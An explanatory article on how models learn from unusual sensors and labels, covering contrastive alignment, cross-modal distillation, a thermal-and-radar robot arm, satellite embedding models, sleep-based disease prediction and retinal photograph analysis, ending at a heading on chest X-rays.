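The plain contrastive loss treats every other recording in the batch as a wrong answer, so it pushes apart consecutive moments of a radar recording even though they show almost identical poses. Zhang and colleagues, who use contrastive alignment to connect poses with echoes, reduce the weight of such near-duplicates to as little as a quarter.

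### How photographs connect sounds to words

Almost nobody has recordings of the same event in all six modalities. Girdhar and colleagues needed only pairs that include an image: photographs with captions, video with sound, photographs with depth, photographs with thermal images, and video with motion readings. They started from image and text encoders that others had aligned on billions of captioned pictures, and kept both fixed. Then they trained a new encoder for each remaining modality to match the image embeddings.

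Suppose the embeddings of a dog photograph and the word "dog" are already close together. The sound encoder learns to place a bark's embedding near those of video frames showing the dog that made it. This also brings the bark close to the word "dog", even though no training example paired barks with words. To classify a new sound, software compares the sound's embedding with those of several text descriptions and picks the closest.

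Geometry alone doesn't ensure that this works. If a bark and a word each have a similarity of 0.9 to the same picture, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. But if each has a similarity of 0.7 to the picture, their similarity to each other could be zero. Researchers therefore have to test whether the indirect link holds.

ImageBind did quite well on sound. It chose the right category out of 50 for 66.9% of sounds, close to the 68.6% of AudioCLIP, an earlier model trained on sounds with text labels. The best specialist model reached 97.0%. ImageBind also recognised ten types of room from depth data alone with 54.0% accuracy, compared with 10% by guessing. It identified 108 activities from motion sensors worn by people with 25.0% accuracy, compared with 0.9% by guessing.

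The thermal result was much weaker. ImageBind was 63.4% accurate at classifying whether a thermal image showed a person, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because its thermal training data came only from LLVIP, a collection so small that Girdhar and colleagues repeated it 50 times during training. The quality of the pairing also matters. On another test, depth accuracy fell from 26.7% to 16.0% when random crops of the image and depth map no longer showed the same part of the scene.

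The loss also has a bias that more data would not remove. It rewards a thermal encoder for whatever helps to pick out the matching photograph, which is the information that the two modalities share. If a pipe behind a plaster wall is hot and the photograph gives no hint of it, representing the pipe does not reduce the loss, though the encoder might still do so by accident. Contrastive alignment with photographs is therefore useful for connecting a sensor to existing words and categories, but it is a poor way to teach a model what only the sensor can detect. Some later systems connect sensors to a language model directly, and many satellite models learn by filling in hidden parts of their own input, so neither has to rely on photographs.

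### Labels from an instrument or from the future

For some questions, a camera can't provide the labels because the answer isn't visible. Suppose a hospital wants a model to estimate the potassium level in a patient's blood from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A cardiologist may recognise signs of a severe excess but could not label each of 100,000 recordings with an exact value. Engineers can instead use values the hospital's laboratory has already measured. They find patients who had a blood test within, say, an hour of an electrocardiogram, label the recording with the laboratory value, and train the model to predict it.

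The label here does not depend on anyone's ability to read the signal. If potassium affects the heart's electrical activity in ways that no cardiologist has noticed, a model can still learn to detect them. Identity can be labelled without reading the signal too. Zhao and colleagues used RF-Pose's skeletons to recognise 100 people by their walk, with the participants' names as the labels. The system was right 83.4% of the time in the open and 84.4% through a wall.

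Later events can also supply labels that don't exist when the data is collected. Joy Milne smelled Parkinson's disease on her husband years before his diagnosis. To build a model that detects the disease this early, researchers could freeze skin swabs from many healthy people, wait several years, and then train the model to tell the swabs of those who developed the disease from the rest.

Waiting for diagnoses is expensive, but stopping too early makes some labels wrong. If 200 of 10,000 volunteers already have the disease in a hidden form, but doctors have diagnosed only 100 of them when training starts, the other 100 go into the data as healthy. They make up about 1% of the group labeled healthy, so a model can probably still learn the pattern. The wrong labels distort the test much more. A perfect model would flag all 200 people, but only 100 would have a diagnosis on record, so the researchers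 would conclude that half of its alarms were false.

Another problem is that doctors do not order tests at random. If the hospital measures potassium mainly in patients with kidney disease, the model may learn to recognise kidney disease and predict a potassium level typical of it. It would then do well on the hospital's own records but badly on the general population. A camera next to a radar does not select people in this way, because it labels everyone who walks past.

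### Signals that exist only in training

In 2009 Vapnik and Vashist introduced the term *learning using privileged information* for cases where a learner has extra information about its training examples that it will not have later. The idea comes from human teaching, where a teacher gives explanations and comparisons along with the right answers, but the student doesn't have that help in the exam.

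*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) uses the example of biopsies. Each training case includes an image of the tissue, a pathologist's written report and a diagnosis. After training, the model gets only the image. It could predict the report from the image and then diagnose from both, but writing a whole report is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous. By the data-processing inequality, the predicted report would also add no information to the image.

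The paper proposes *distillation* instead, a technique in which one model learns from another's outputs. It has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the diagnosis from the reports.
2. Run the teacher on every training report and keep its probabilities, called soft labels. Dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature makes the probabilities less extreme.
3. Train a student to predict the diagnosis from the images, using the true diagnoses and the soft labels together.

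The student's loss is a weighted average:

loss = (1 − λ) × (error against the diagnosis) + λ × (error against the soft label)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher.

Soft labels help because they show how clear-cut each case was. Suppose many biopsies look the same in the image, and 70% of them are cancerous. A student that estimates this figure from 20 yes-or-no diagnoses will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Now suppose that, going by the reports, half of these biopsies are probable cancers, to which the teacher gives 90%, and half are doubtful, to which it gives 50%. If those probabilities are right, averaging 20 soft labels gives a typical error of about 4.5 points. The student would need diagnoses from about 105 biopsies to get that close without soft labels.

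The gain disappears if the reports settle every case, because the teacher's probabilities are then all 0 or 100%, the same as the diagnoses the student already had. It can also disappear if the teacher learned from the same few cases and its probabilities are unreliable. The gain shrinks as the number of training cases grows, since the student could eventually learn the 70% without help. *Detection under Privileged Information* (2016), which applied distillation to detectors that lack some of their training features at runtime, claims a significant benefit "in many cases", not all.

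When the teacher and the student use different modalities, engineers call this *cross-modal distillation*. RF-Pose is an example, but its student is in a very different position from the one that diagnoses biopsies, which has less information than its teacher and already has the true answers. The radio student has only its teacher's answers to learn from, so it needs a confident teacher. Its signal also contains information that the teacher's lacks.

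### Can a student beat its teacher?

An obvious objection to training any model on another model's answers is that the student could never do better than its teacher. The student's loss measures its disagreement with the teacher, so a student that trained perfectly would reproduce the teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

A student model can be more accurate than the teacher that labels its training data, because the student often can't predict the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher has to say whether a room is occupied and is wrong 20% of the time, with errors unrelated to the radio signal the student receives. Then 80% of the radio recordings of occupied rooms are labeled "occupied". The student minimizes its loss by giving that label a probability of 80% for these recordings, so if it has to choose one answer, it chooses "occupied" every time. The same applies to empty rooms,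 so the student is always right even though the teacher is right only 80% of the time.

The student needs enough examples for the errors to average out. With five similar recordings, the majority label is wrong about 6% of the time, and with 25 it is wrong less than once in a thousand. More examples do not remove an error that the student can predict from its input. If the camera's model always places a seated person's knees 5 cm too low, and the radio signal differs between sitting and standing, the student will learn to place them 5 cm too low as well.

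RF-Pose provides evidence on both sides. At the loose threshold, it outscored its teacher, OpenPose, 93.3 to 77.8. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to false alarms by OpenPose, which sometimes found a skeleton in a poster or a window reflection. In radio signals, a wall with a poster looks much like any other wall, and most walls in the training data weren't labeled with a skeleton, so the student couldn't learn to make the same mistake.

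Averaging out errors is only part of the explanation. RF-Pose used three seconds of input for each answer, while OpenPose used a single frame, and Zhao and colleagues believe this is why RF-Pose was better at locating heads, necks and hips. A vision model that works on video would have been a fairer comparison. On the other hand, the researchers left badly lit images out of both training and testing, so OpenPose wasn't tested in some of the conditions where cameras work worst.

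At the strict threshold, the teacher, OpenPose, scored 72.6 and the student, RF-Pose, scored 70.7. The gap was widest for small, fast-moving body parts such as ankles, where OpenPose scored 68.3 and RF-Pose 54.7. The camera images here were clear and the radio signal was blurred, so even perfect labels would probably not have made RF-Pose as accurate as OpenPose.

The objection no longer applies behind the wall, where the teacher cannot label anyone. The student's success there depends on how closely a hidden person's reflections resemble a visible person's, and on what the training data leaves out. If many of the recordings had included people behind a partition, hidden from the camera but within radio range, OpenPose would have labeled those places empty. Training would then have penalized the student for every hidden person it found, and with enough such examples, the student would have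 learned to ignore weakened reflections. Engineers can prevent this only by discarding the teacher's labels wherever it cannot see, or by putting another camera on the far side, as Zhao and colleagues did for their test.

The camera's position can affect what a student model learns even when the camera has a clear view. RF-Pose gives joints as positions in the camera's picture, so the network has to learn where the camera stood as well as how people move. *Breaking Coordinate Overfitting* (2026) argues that visual supervision makes Wi-Fi models overfit to the camera's viewpoint relative to the Wi-Fi equipment. Such a model can do very well until someone moves the router. Longer recordings from the same positions would not reveal the problem, because the relation between camera and equipment would not change.

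## What have models done with heat, radar, satellite and body sensors?

RF-Pose can locate people through a wall, but it does nothing else. Since 2025, researchers have used unusual sensors in more general systems. These include a robot arm that follows written instructions, two satellite models that summarise Earth's entire land surface, and a medical model that predicts illness from one night's sleep.

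All of them are open to the *instrument objection* that the results may be due to the sensor, because a person looking at its display might do as well as the model. None of the teams tested people on the main task, so we have to judge the objection by how readable the display is and whether simpler methods get as much out of the same readings.

### A robot arm with a thermal camera and a radar

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Most such models use only ordinary cameras. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniVLA*, a project of Microsoft Research Asia and two American universities, added a thermal camera, a radar and a ring of six microphones to a small robot arm. They gave it three tasks:

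- pick up the cold one of two drinks and put it in a container
- open whichever closed cardboard or foam box has something in it
- uncover a phone that is ringing under a piece of clothing

The thermal camera already produces a picture. The radar and the microphones don't, because each antenna or microphone records only a wave. *Beamforming* turns these waves into a picture by using the small differences in when they arrive. Sound from a phone on the left reaches the left-hand microphones slightly before the others. The software picks a direction, calculates the delay that a wave from there would have at each microphone, undoes these delays and adds the waves together. If the phone is in that direction, the waves line up and reinforce each other, and otherwise they partly cancel. Repeating this for every direction gives a heatmap with a bright patch at the phone. The brightness for a direction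 θ to the side and φ upwards is

I(θ,φ) = 20 log₁₀ |Σₖ Aₖ exp(j(ψₖ − Φₖ))|

where Aₖ is the strength of the wave at microphone k, ψₖ is its phase (how far through its cycle it is), Φₖ is the phase that a wave from the chosen direction would have there, and j is the square root of −1. Six waves of strength 1 that line up add to 6, or about 15.6 decibels. Six waves with phases spread evenly around the cycle add to zero. The radar's heatmap works in the same way, with antennas and echoes.

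Guo and colleagues did not simply give these heatmaps to the robot's model. They combined each one with a photograph into a *sensor-masked image*. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, takes the instruction and the photograph and names the relevant objects, such as "cardboard boxes". Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines named objects, marks their pixels. Software then lines up the heatmap with the photograph and blends the two inside the outlines:

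masked image = M × [α × heatmap + (1 − α) × photograph] + (1 − M) × photograph

M is 1 inside the outlines and 0 outside. The team set α to 1, so the heatmap completely replaces the photograph inside the outlines. The result looks like an ordinary photograph of a table with the drinks coloured in by temperature.

This format suits the model's vision encoder, which the team left unchanged after its training on ordinary photographs. The format also let the team use little new training data. They recorded 100 demonstrations each for the drink and the phone, and 200 for the boxes, because opening a box is a harder movement to learn.

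Each system then made 25 attempts at each task, with the objects in random positions:

| Input to the robot's model | Cold drink | Box with an object | Ringing phone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras | 28% | 8% | 40% | 25% |
| Sensor images without masking | 52% | 68% | 48% | 56% |
| Sensor-masked images | 80% | 84% | 88% | 84% |

The robot with ordinary cameras sometimes succeeds because it can guess, and with two drinks a random choice is right half the time. Guo and colleagues call the middle row raw sensor input, but they applied beamforming there too, so this baseline had the same readable heatmaps.

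The result holds without the ringing-phone task, which most people could do by ear. On the other two tasks, the averages are 18% with ordinary cameras, 60% with unmasked sensor images and 82% with masked ones.

The small number of trials matters more. For the boxes, 84% means 21 successes out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 94%. Masked images led to only four more successes than unmasked ones on that task, which could be luck. Across all three tasks, masked images led to 63 successes out of 75 and unmasked ones to 42, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. Success also depended on the robot model. It averaged 84% with SmolVLA, which had trained on data from similar robot arms, but 64% with another model called π₀.

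A further experiment measured choosing the right object separately from handling it. The team trained the model on 800 mixed demonstrations. They then changed the drinks, used foam boxes, covered the phone with towels, and gave the model 25 new demonstrations of each task. With masked images, the robot chose the right box 92% of the time, compared with 52% for unmasked heatmaps from the same radar. Without the 800 demonstrations, it chose the right drink every time but completed the rest of the task only 24% of the time, because of problems with its movements.

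### Would a person do as well with the heatmap?

A person who could see the same sensor display could almost certainly do these tasks too. Guo and colleagues write that a heatmap shows the surroundings "in a direct way for human understanding", so a person could point to the bright box or the cold drink on the screen. Even without the screen, they could touch the drinks and shake the boxes. OmniVLA is good evidence that extra sensors let a robot do tasks that its cameras can't support, but it isn't evidence that the robot perceives more than a person with the same display would.

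The sensor takes the reading, and the model connects it to an instruction and a movement, so nobody has to watch the screen. This could be very useful in a warehouse with thousands of closed boxes.

The masking also discards information, because the software keeps sensor readings only inside objects that GPT-4o named from a photograph. Heat from a pipe behind a plaster wall would be missing from the masked image unless GPT-4o happened to name the wall. In complete darkness, the photograph would provide no outlines to fill. Donoghue's complaint that engineers simplify data for human eyes applies here too, although this data is simplified for an encoder trained on people's photographs. The team had a practical reason to accept the loss, since masked images reached about the same success rate on the drink task as unmasked ones with half as many demonstrations.

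### A year of satellite passes in 64 numbers

People can also read a single satellite image fairly easily, even in infrared, once software has given it false colours, but a year of images is harder. The European satellite pair Sentinel-2 photographs each place on land about every five days in visible and infrared light. Sentinel-1 sends out radar waves about 5.5 cm long, which pass through cloud, and records the echoes. Wheat and maize may look alike on a day in June but differ over the year, because they sprout, ripen and dry at different times.

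AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google DeepMind, compresses such a history into an embedding of 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. To map oil-palm plantations, for example, someone can then train a very simple program on the embeddings of a few hundred known places. To make the embeddings informative, Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, trained one part of the model to compress a sequence of images and other parts to reconstruct from the embedding what each instrument measured at a given time. Training therefore favours using all 64 numbers for information that helps with these reconstructions.

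The instruments that the model has to reconstruct are not all instruments that it receives. In use, it takes only images from Sentinel-2, radar from Sentinel-1, and optical and thermal images from the American Landsat satellites. The other sources appear only as targets during training:

- a Japanese radar with longer waves, which get further through dense vegetation
- a laser on the International Space Station that measures the height of plants
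- elevation and climate records
- satellite measurements of gravity, which show changes in stored water
- an American land-cover map
- Wikipedia articles and species records tied to a location

AlphaEarth combines both situations from the example of the car on the dark road. The Sentinel-1 radar provides information about the field in question. The laser has sampled only scattered spots, so it can at most teach the model what tall trees tend to look like in the other instruments' data. During training, the model reconstructed the laser's height measurements with an average error of about 3.85 m.

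Brown and colleagues tested the embeddings on 15 mapping tasks. With up to 300 labelled places per category, the errors were on average about 23.9% smaller than those of the next-best method on each task. With ten places per category, the average reduction fell to 10.4%, and only eight of the 15 improvements were clearly larger than the random variation. With one place per category, the average reduction was 4.2%.

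AlphaEarth's most striking result was for evapotranspiration, the water that passes from soil and plants into the air. It explained 58% of the variation between places, and no other method explained more than 20%. But the values it was tested against were estimates from an ensemble of six computer models that also use satellite data. The result shows that AlphaEarth can reproduce a calculation that takes a lot of computing, which is useful, but it doesn't show how well AlphaEarth or the ensemble estimates actual evapotranspiration.

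Some simple competitors did surprisingly well elsewhere. For oil palm, the next-best predictor used only latitude, longitude and elevation, presumably because the crop grows in hot lowlands. Some satellite tasks require little beyond the colours people can see. A vision model trained on everyday photographs, given only the red, green and blue satellite channels, came second at classifying land use. At detecting changes in land use without training on labelled examples, it scored 72.9% and AlphaEarth 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

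### Tessera and the Barlow Twins objective

A team led from the University of Cambridge developed Tessera, which has the same purpose but learns differently. It uses only Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data and produces 128 numbers per square. According to ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper on the model appeared in June at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, and the embeddings cover every year from 2017 to 2025. Researchers have used them to track habitat change on protected land in Cumbria, in northern England. ESA contrasts Tessera's open code with AlphaEarth's closed model.

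Two neighbouring wheat fields can have very different satellite records if a cloud covered one of them on the days when the satellite passed. *TESSERA* (Jaffer, Feng and colleagues, 2025) aims to make its embeddings independent of these gaps. It draws 40 usable dates at random from one year of records for a square of land, then draws another 40, with separate draws for the optical and radar records. The model produces one embedding from each set. The two embeddings should match because they describe the same square in the same year.

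Matching alone isn't enough, because a model could give every field on Earth the same embedding and match perfectly. Contrastive alignment solves this by pushing the embeddings of different fields apart. The *Barlow Twins* objective, which Tessera uses, looks at the individual numbers in the embedding instead. It requires each number to agree between the two draws and to be unrelated to the other numbers:

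loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over a large batch of squares, between number i from one draw and number j from the other. If number 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with itself across the two draws, it adds 0.01 to the loss. A number that never varies has no correlation with anything, so it adds 1, which keeps the model from lowering the loss by treating all fields alike.

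The second sum discourages repetition. Its weight λ is 0.005, so two numbers that are exact copies of each other together add only 0.01. But during training Tessera temporarily expands the embedding to 16,384 numbers, which gives the second sum about 268 million terms. If all the numbers were copies of each other, the weighted sum would be about 1.3 million. The first sum would be only 16,384 even if none of the numbers matched between the two draws. Training therefore strongly favours embeddings whose numbers describe different things.

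The embeddings retain patterns that show up regardless of which dates the software draws, such as the timing of the harvest. Training does not penalize nearly identical embeddings for two wheat fields. Both draws also contain radar readings, so encoding a stable pattern that only the radar detects can lower the loss. ImageBind's thermal encoder had to match photographs, so its training did not similarly reward keeping information that only heat shows.

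Jaffer and colleagues compared Tessera with AlphaEarth and a dozen or so other models. With all the available labels, the two compare as follows:

| Task | Measure | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree species, Germany | F1, higher is better | 76.9 | 78.0 |
| Field parcels, France | Overlap with true map, higher is better | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| Forest biomass, Finland | Error in tonnes per hectare, lower is better | 29.6 | 27.4 |
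| Canopy height, Borneo | Error in metres, lower is better | 16.1 | 12.2 |
| Crop map, Austria | Overlap with true map, higher is better | 25.7 | 53.1 |

(F1 combines two kinds of mistake, missed cases and false alarms, in one score, here out of 100.)

On the three existing benchmarks, the models are close. Tessera's big leads are on the Borneo and Austrian tests, which the Tessera team put together, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Tessera's advantage is often larger when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labels, it scored 60.6 to AlphaEarth's 52.8 on German trees. On Finnish biomass, the specialised model that won a public competition slightly beat Tessera, with an error of 25.9 tonnes per hectare against Tessera's 26.6 after the researchers capped implausibly high values.

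### What the radar adds

Jaffer and colleagues ran an ablation on classifying Austrian crops, in which removing the Sentinel-1 radar data lowered the F1 score from 77.3 to 74.2. The radar helped, but the way they trained the model had a larger effect. Removing mixup, a step that blends training examples together, lowered the score by 11.1 points, and removing the whole pretraining stage lowered it by 33.5.

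A crop test in Austria probably understates the radar's value in cloudier places. The radar's great advantage is that it works through cloud, and the team found that accuracy dropped sharply only where there were fewer than roughly 10 to 20 clear optical images a year. Much of the humid tropics has persistent cloud, but the ablation did not cover such a region.

For AlphaEarth, Brown and colleagues instead added sources one group at a time, starting with optical images, then radar, laser data, environmental records and annotations such as Wikipedia. Accuracy was highest with every group included on 11 of the 15 tasks, though each new group tended to add less than the one before. One exception was oil palm, where accuracy was highest with only the optical, radar and laser groups. The researchers attribute this to the information these groups provide about what is under the canopy.

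The order in which sources are added affects how much credit each one gets. As with the last term in the chain rule, a group's gain counts only what earlier groups had not already supplied. The radar step also mixes two effects, since Sentinel-1 is an input while the Japanese radar is only a training target. The laser is a cleaner test because AlphaEarth never receives laser data in use, so any improvement from it must come from training. Adding the laser produced a statistically significant gain on the tasks that Brown and colleagues highlight.

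### Would a person do as well with the satellite images?

People can identify broad categories themselves, and their judgments supply some of the labels used to score models. People made the oil-palm labels, for example, by examining imagery. A model's score against such labels can't show that it is better than the people who made them.

The Austrian crop labels, by contrast, come from a government register of farm parcels, and the Borneo heights come from an airborne laser. To match the models there, a person would have to weigh a lot of numbers. Five Sentinel-2 channels on 40 dates give 200 readings for each square, or two million for a square kilometre of 10,000 squares, not counting the radar readings.

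An agronomist could plot a single field's greenness over the year and might well name the crop, so for that field the model may have no advantage except speed. Nobody could do this by hand for a whole country, but conventional software could, so the important comparison is with older algorithms, and AlphaEarth outperformed them. Brown and colleagues gave the competing methods, which included cloud-free averages of the images and formulas that fit seasonal curves to each square, the same satellite inputs as AlphaEarth wherever the method allowed it. AlphaEarth's lead over methods with the same inputs must come from the model and its training, including the extra sources it trained on.

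### Predicting illness from one night of sleep

A sleep clinic records a patient's brain waves, eye movements, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing through the night. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes SleepFM, a model built from such recordings that predicts diseases doctors diagnose later. The recordings cover more than 585,000 hours of sleep from about 65,000 people. The model is tiny by current standards, with about 4.4 million adjustable numbers, and its first stage of training took 15 hours on one graphics processor.

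That first stage needs no diagnoses. The researchers divide the signals into four groups: brain and eyes, heart, muscles, and breathing. They then use contrastive alignment to match each group's embedding of a five-minute stretch of sleep with the average embedding of the other three groups. For example, the model learns to match a heart signal with the brain, muscle and breathing signals recorded at the same time.

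In the second stage, the labels came from later events, as in the example of the frozen skin swabs. The team linked the Stanford clinic's recordings to health records and trained the model to predict 1,041 categories of disease. A diagnosis counted only if it first appeared more than seven days after the night in the clinic.

The main score is the *C-index*, the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who developed the disease sooner. Guessing scores 0.5. Among 5,019 Stanford patients kept out of training, SleepFM reached at least 0.75 for 130 of the 1,041 categories. It scored 0.85 for dementia and 0.80 for heart failure.

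These figures need a baseline, because age alone predicts a good deal of illness. Thapa and colleagues trained a small model on only age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity. It scored 0.79 for death from any cause and SleepFM scored 0.84, which means SleepFM ranks about five more pairs correctly out of every hundred.

The differences vary by type of disease. The table uses a similar score, the probability that a patient who develops the disease within six years gets a higher risk than one who doesn't, averaged over all the diseases in a group:

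| Disease group | Four demographic facts | Sleep model without first stage, plus age and sex | SleepFM, sleep signals only | SleepFM plus age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mental | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Respiratory | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Tumours | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The model in the second column of scores had the same design as SleepFM and the same recordings of the patients whose diagnoses it was predicting, but it skipped the first stage of training. Its predictions were no better than those based on four facts from a registration form. The recordings contained useful information about these patients, but a model trained only on that task failed to extract it.

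The signals behind the "signals only" column also carry information about age and sex. SleepFM can estimate a person's age from the recording with an average error of 7.3 years, and it is fairly good at identifying their sex. For tumours, the signals alone do exactly as well as the demographic facts, so they may largely be a substitute for those facts. Age and sex may also explain much of SleepFM's score of 0.90 for prostate cancer, which occurs only in people with a prostate and mostly in old age. Neurological diseases are better evidence that the signals add information beyond demographics. For senile dementia, SleepFM's C-index was 0.99 against 0.87 for the demographic model, and for developmental delays it was 0.80 against 0.58.

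Thapa and colleagues also found that brain signals were most useful for predicting neurological and mental conditions, heart signals for circulatory ones, and breathing signals for respiratory and metabolic ones. Combining all the signals worked best overall. The model still performed reasonably well on Stanford patients from 2020 onwards, with a score of 0.83 for predicting death. Using data from a separate study of adults over 40, the team retrained the final part of the model on 3,291 people and tested it on 2,000 others. SleepFM beat the demographic model on five of the six conditions available in that data.

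Doctors had referred most of the people in the collection to a sleep clinic. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the predictions apply to everyone else. It may also make some predictions too easy. If a doctor suspects heart failure, orders a sleep study and confirms the diagnosis two weeks later, the case counts as a successful forecast, though the patient was already ill. The demographic baseline is also rather weak because it leaves out blood pressure, smoking and existing illnesses, which a doctor assessing risk would ask about.

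### Would a specialist do as well with the sleep recording?

Nine hours of sleep recorded on up to 23 channels can yield about 95 million readings at the model's sampling rate. Specialists use these recordings for the narrower purpose of dividing the night into sleep stages, usually in 30-second steps, and counting interruptions in breathing. On tasks like these, which people can already do, SleepFM mostly imitates them. Its average F1 scores for sleep stages were 0.70 to 0.78 against the experts' labels, about the same as existing specialised programs. On one outside dataset it scored only 0.55 and fell behind those programs.

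A model that predicts long-term risk from sleep recordings has little expert reading to imitate. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* points out that clinics often summarize a whole night with the apnea-hypopnea index, the number of times per hour that breathing stops or becomes shallow, which has limited value for predicting a patient's future. A clearer display wouldn't solve this problem, just as it wouldn't for the thousands of compounds in breath, so the instrument objection is much weaker here than for the robot arm.

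SleepFM's lead of 0.05 on mortality is good evidence that a night's recording contains information that the four demographic facts don't. It is still unclear whether the model gets more out of the recording than a technician's summary does. Thapa and colleagues didn't ask sleep specialists to rank the patients by their risk of dementia. They also didn't test a simple model that combined age and sex with the numbers technicians already produce, such as the apnea-hypopnea index, the amount of dream sleep and the share of the night spent asleep. Earlier research links several of these numbers to mortality, so this simple model could well beat the demographic baseline.

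## Can models find what people miss in images people already use?

Sleep clinics already had the equipment that made SleepFM's recordings, so only the model used to analyze them was new. Eye photographs and chest X-rays are a cleaner test of what a model can add, because doctors have examined both for generations and know fairly well what they can see in them. Anything extra that a model finds must come from analyzing the same image in finer detail.

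### Sex, age and blood pressure from a photograph of the eye

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye. It shows the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Eye doctors check these pictures for damage from diabetes and other diseases, but they had not learned to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained models on about 1.8 million fundus photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the photographs came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The labels were recorded facts about each patient.

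On photographs of new patients, the model had an *AUC* of 0.97 for sex. This is the measure in the table of SleepFM's results, here the probability that a man's photograph gets a higher score for "male" than a woman's. Guessing gives 0.5. For facts that come as numbers, the natural comparison is with guessing the average for everyone:

| Fact about the patient | Error when guessing the average | Model's error | Variation explained |
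|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.06 years | 3.26 years | 74% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 14.57 mmHg | 11.35 mmHg | 36% |
| Body mass index | 3.62 | 3.29 | 13% |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 1.67 points | 1.39 points | 9% |

The model predicted age well but could barely predict weight or blood sugar. Its success with blood pressure is less surprising than its success with sex, because doctors already knew that high blood pressure can visibly damage the retina. The model may also have predicted blood pressure partly from age, since blood pressure tends to rise as people get older. Its blood pressure predictions levelled off above about 150 mmHg, where doctors would most want them to be accurate.

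Poplin and colleagues also predicted who would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years. Their model had an AUC of 0.70 using the photograph alone, compared with 0.66 for age alone and 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Adding the photograph to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72, so the model may mostly have recovered risk factors that a nurse could have written down. There were only 105 events in the test, though, so a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

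*Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) claims that a system called ORAiCLE is up to 12% more accurate than a conventional risk score. That figure comes from ORAiCLE's developers, who trained it on age, sex and ethnicity as well as photographs.

The result for sex has held up. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated it. Doctors who wrote no code then replicated it with an automated tool and 84,743 UK Biobank photographs, reaching an AUC of 0.93 (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*). Their model was right 86.5% of the time on UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Most of the drop seems to come from disease. The model was right for 85.4% of the hospital's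 healthy eyes, but only 69.4% of eyes with damage to the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision.

### Teaching people what a model found

If people can't tell a patient's sex from an image of the eye, either their vision isn't good enough or they have never learned where to look. Eye doctors usually know their patients' sex already, so they have had the labels but no reason to learn from them. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* allows for both explanations, suggesting that experts overlook new signs because current dogma steers what they look for or because the images are too complex for them to grasp fully.

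Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a small model to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not use diseases that are more common in one sex. They then made heat maps of the areas that influenced its answers, and used software to alter photographs so that the model would rate them as more male or more female. In the "male" versions, the vessels and the optic disc stood out more.

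A heat map shows which part of an image a model used but not which feature it used there, so Delavari and colleagues used heat maps only to come up with hypotheses. They wrote down 14, such as "male eyes have more vessel branches", and tested each one on 100 new photographs. Nine showed a significant difference between men and women. They tested those nine again on another 400 photographs, and five were confirmed. Men's retinas had longer vessels, more vessel branches, more branching points, greater vessel coverage in the upper outer part, and a darker area around the optic disc.

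Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images looked at pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and picked the male. Both groups then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs, each followed by the right answer. Then they took the test again.

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
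| People with no experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

An AUC measures how often a model would pick the male from a pair, so these percentages are comparable with the model's scores. Delavari and colleagues' own model, trained on only 3,306 photographs, had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. People with 15 minutes of training were therefore about as good as the model used to teach them, or slightly worse. Years of experience looking at retinas made no difference to people's results. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an earlier study of sexing day-old chicks, in which novices matched professionals once they were told which feature to look for.

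The experiment had no group that practised without the presentation, so some of the improvement may have come from the practice pairs. The published differences are also small. Based on the 400 photographs, someone who only counted branching points would pick the male eye about 58% of the time. To reach 66%, people probably had to combine several signs or pick up others on their own.

Poplin and colleagues' model is still far ahead. Training raised the ophthalmologists' accuracy from about 52% to 66%. The model's AUC of 0.97 corresponds to 97%, so training closed a little under a third of the gap. The photographs were different, and longer training might help people improve further. But at least part of the human limit here comes from not having been trained in what to look for, and marking the right features on the display would probably help.

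The rest of the gap may depend on combining many faint signs. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults for a formula that predicts sex from conventionally measured features, including the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the path of the vessels. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, it is still unclear which specific features the best models' predictions depend on.

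### Race in chest X-rays

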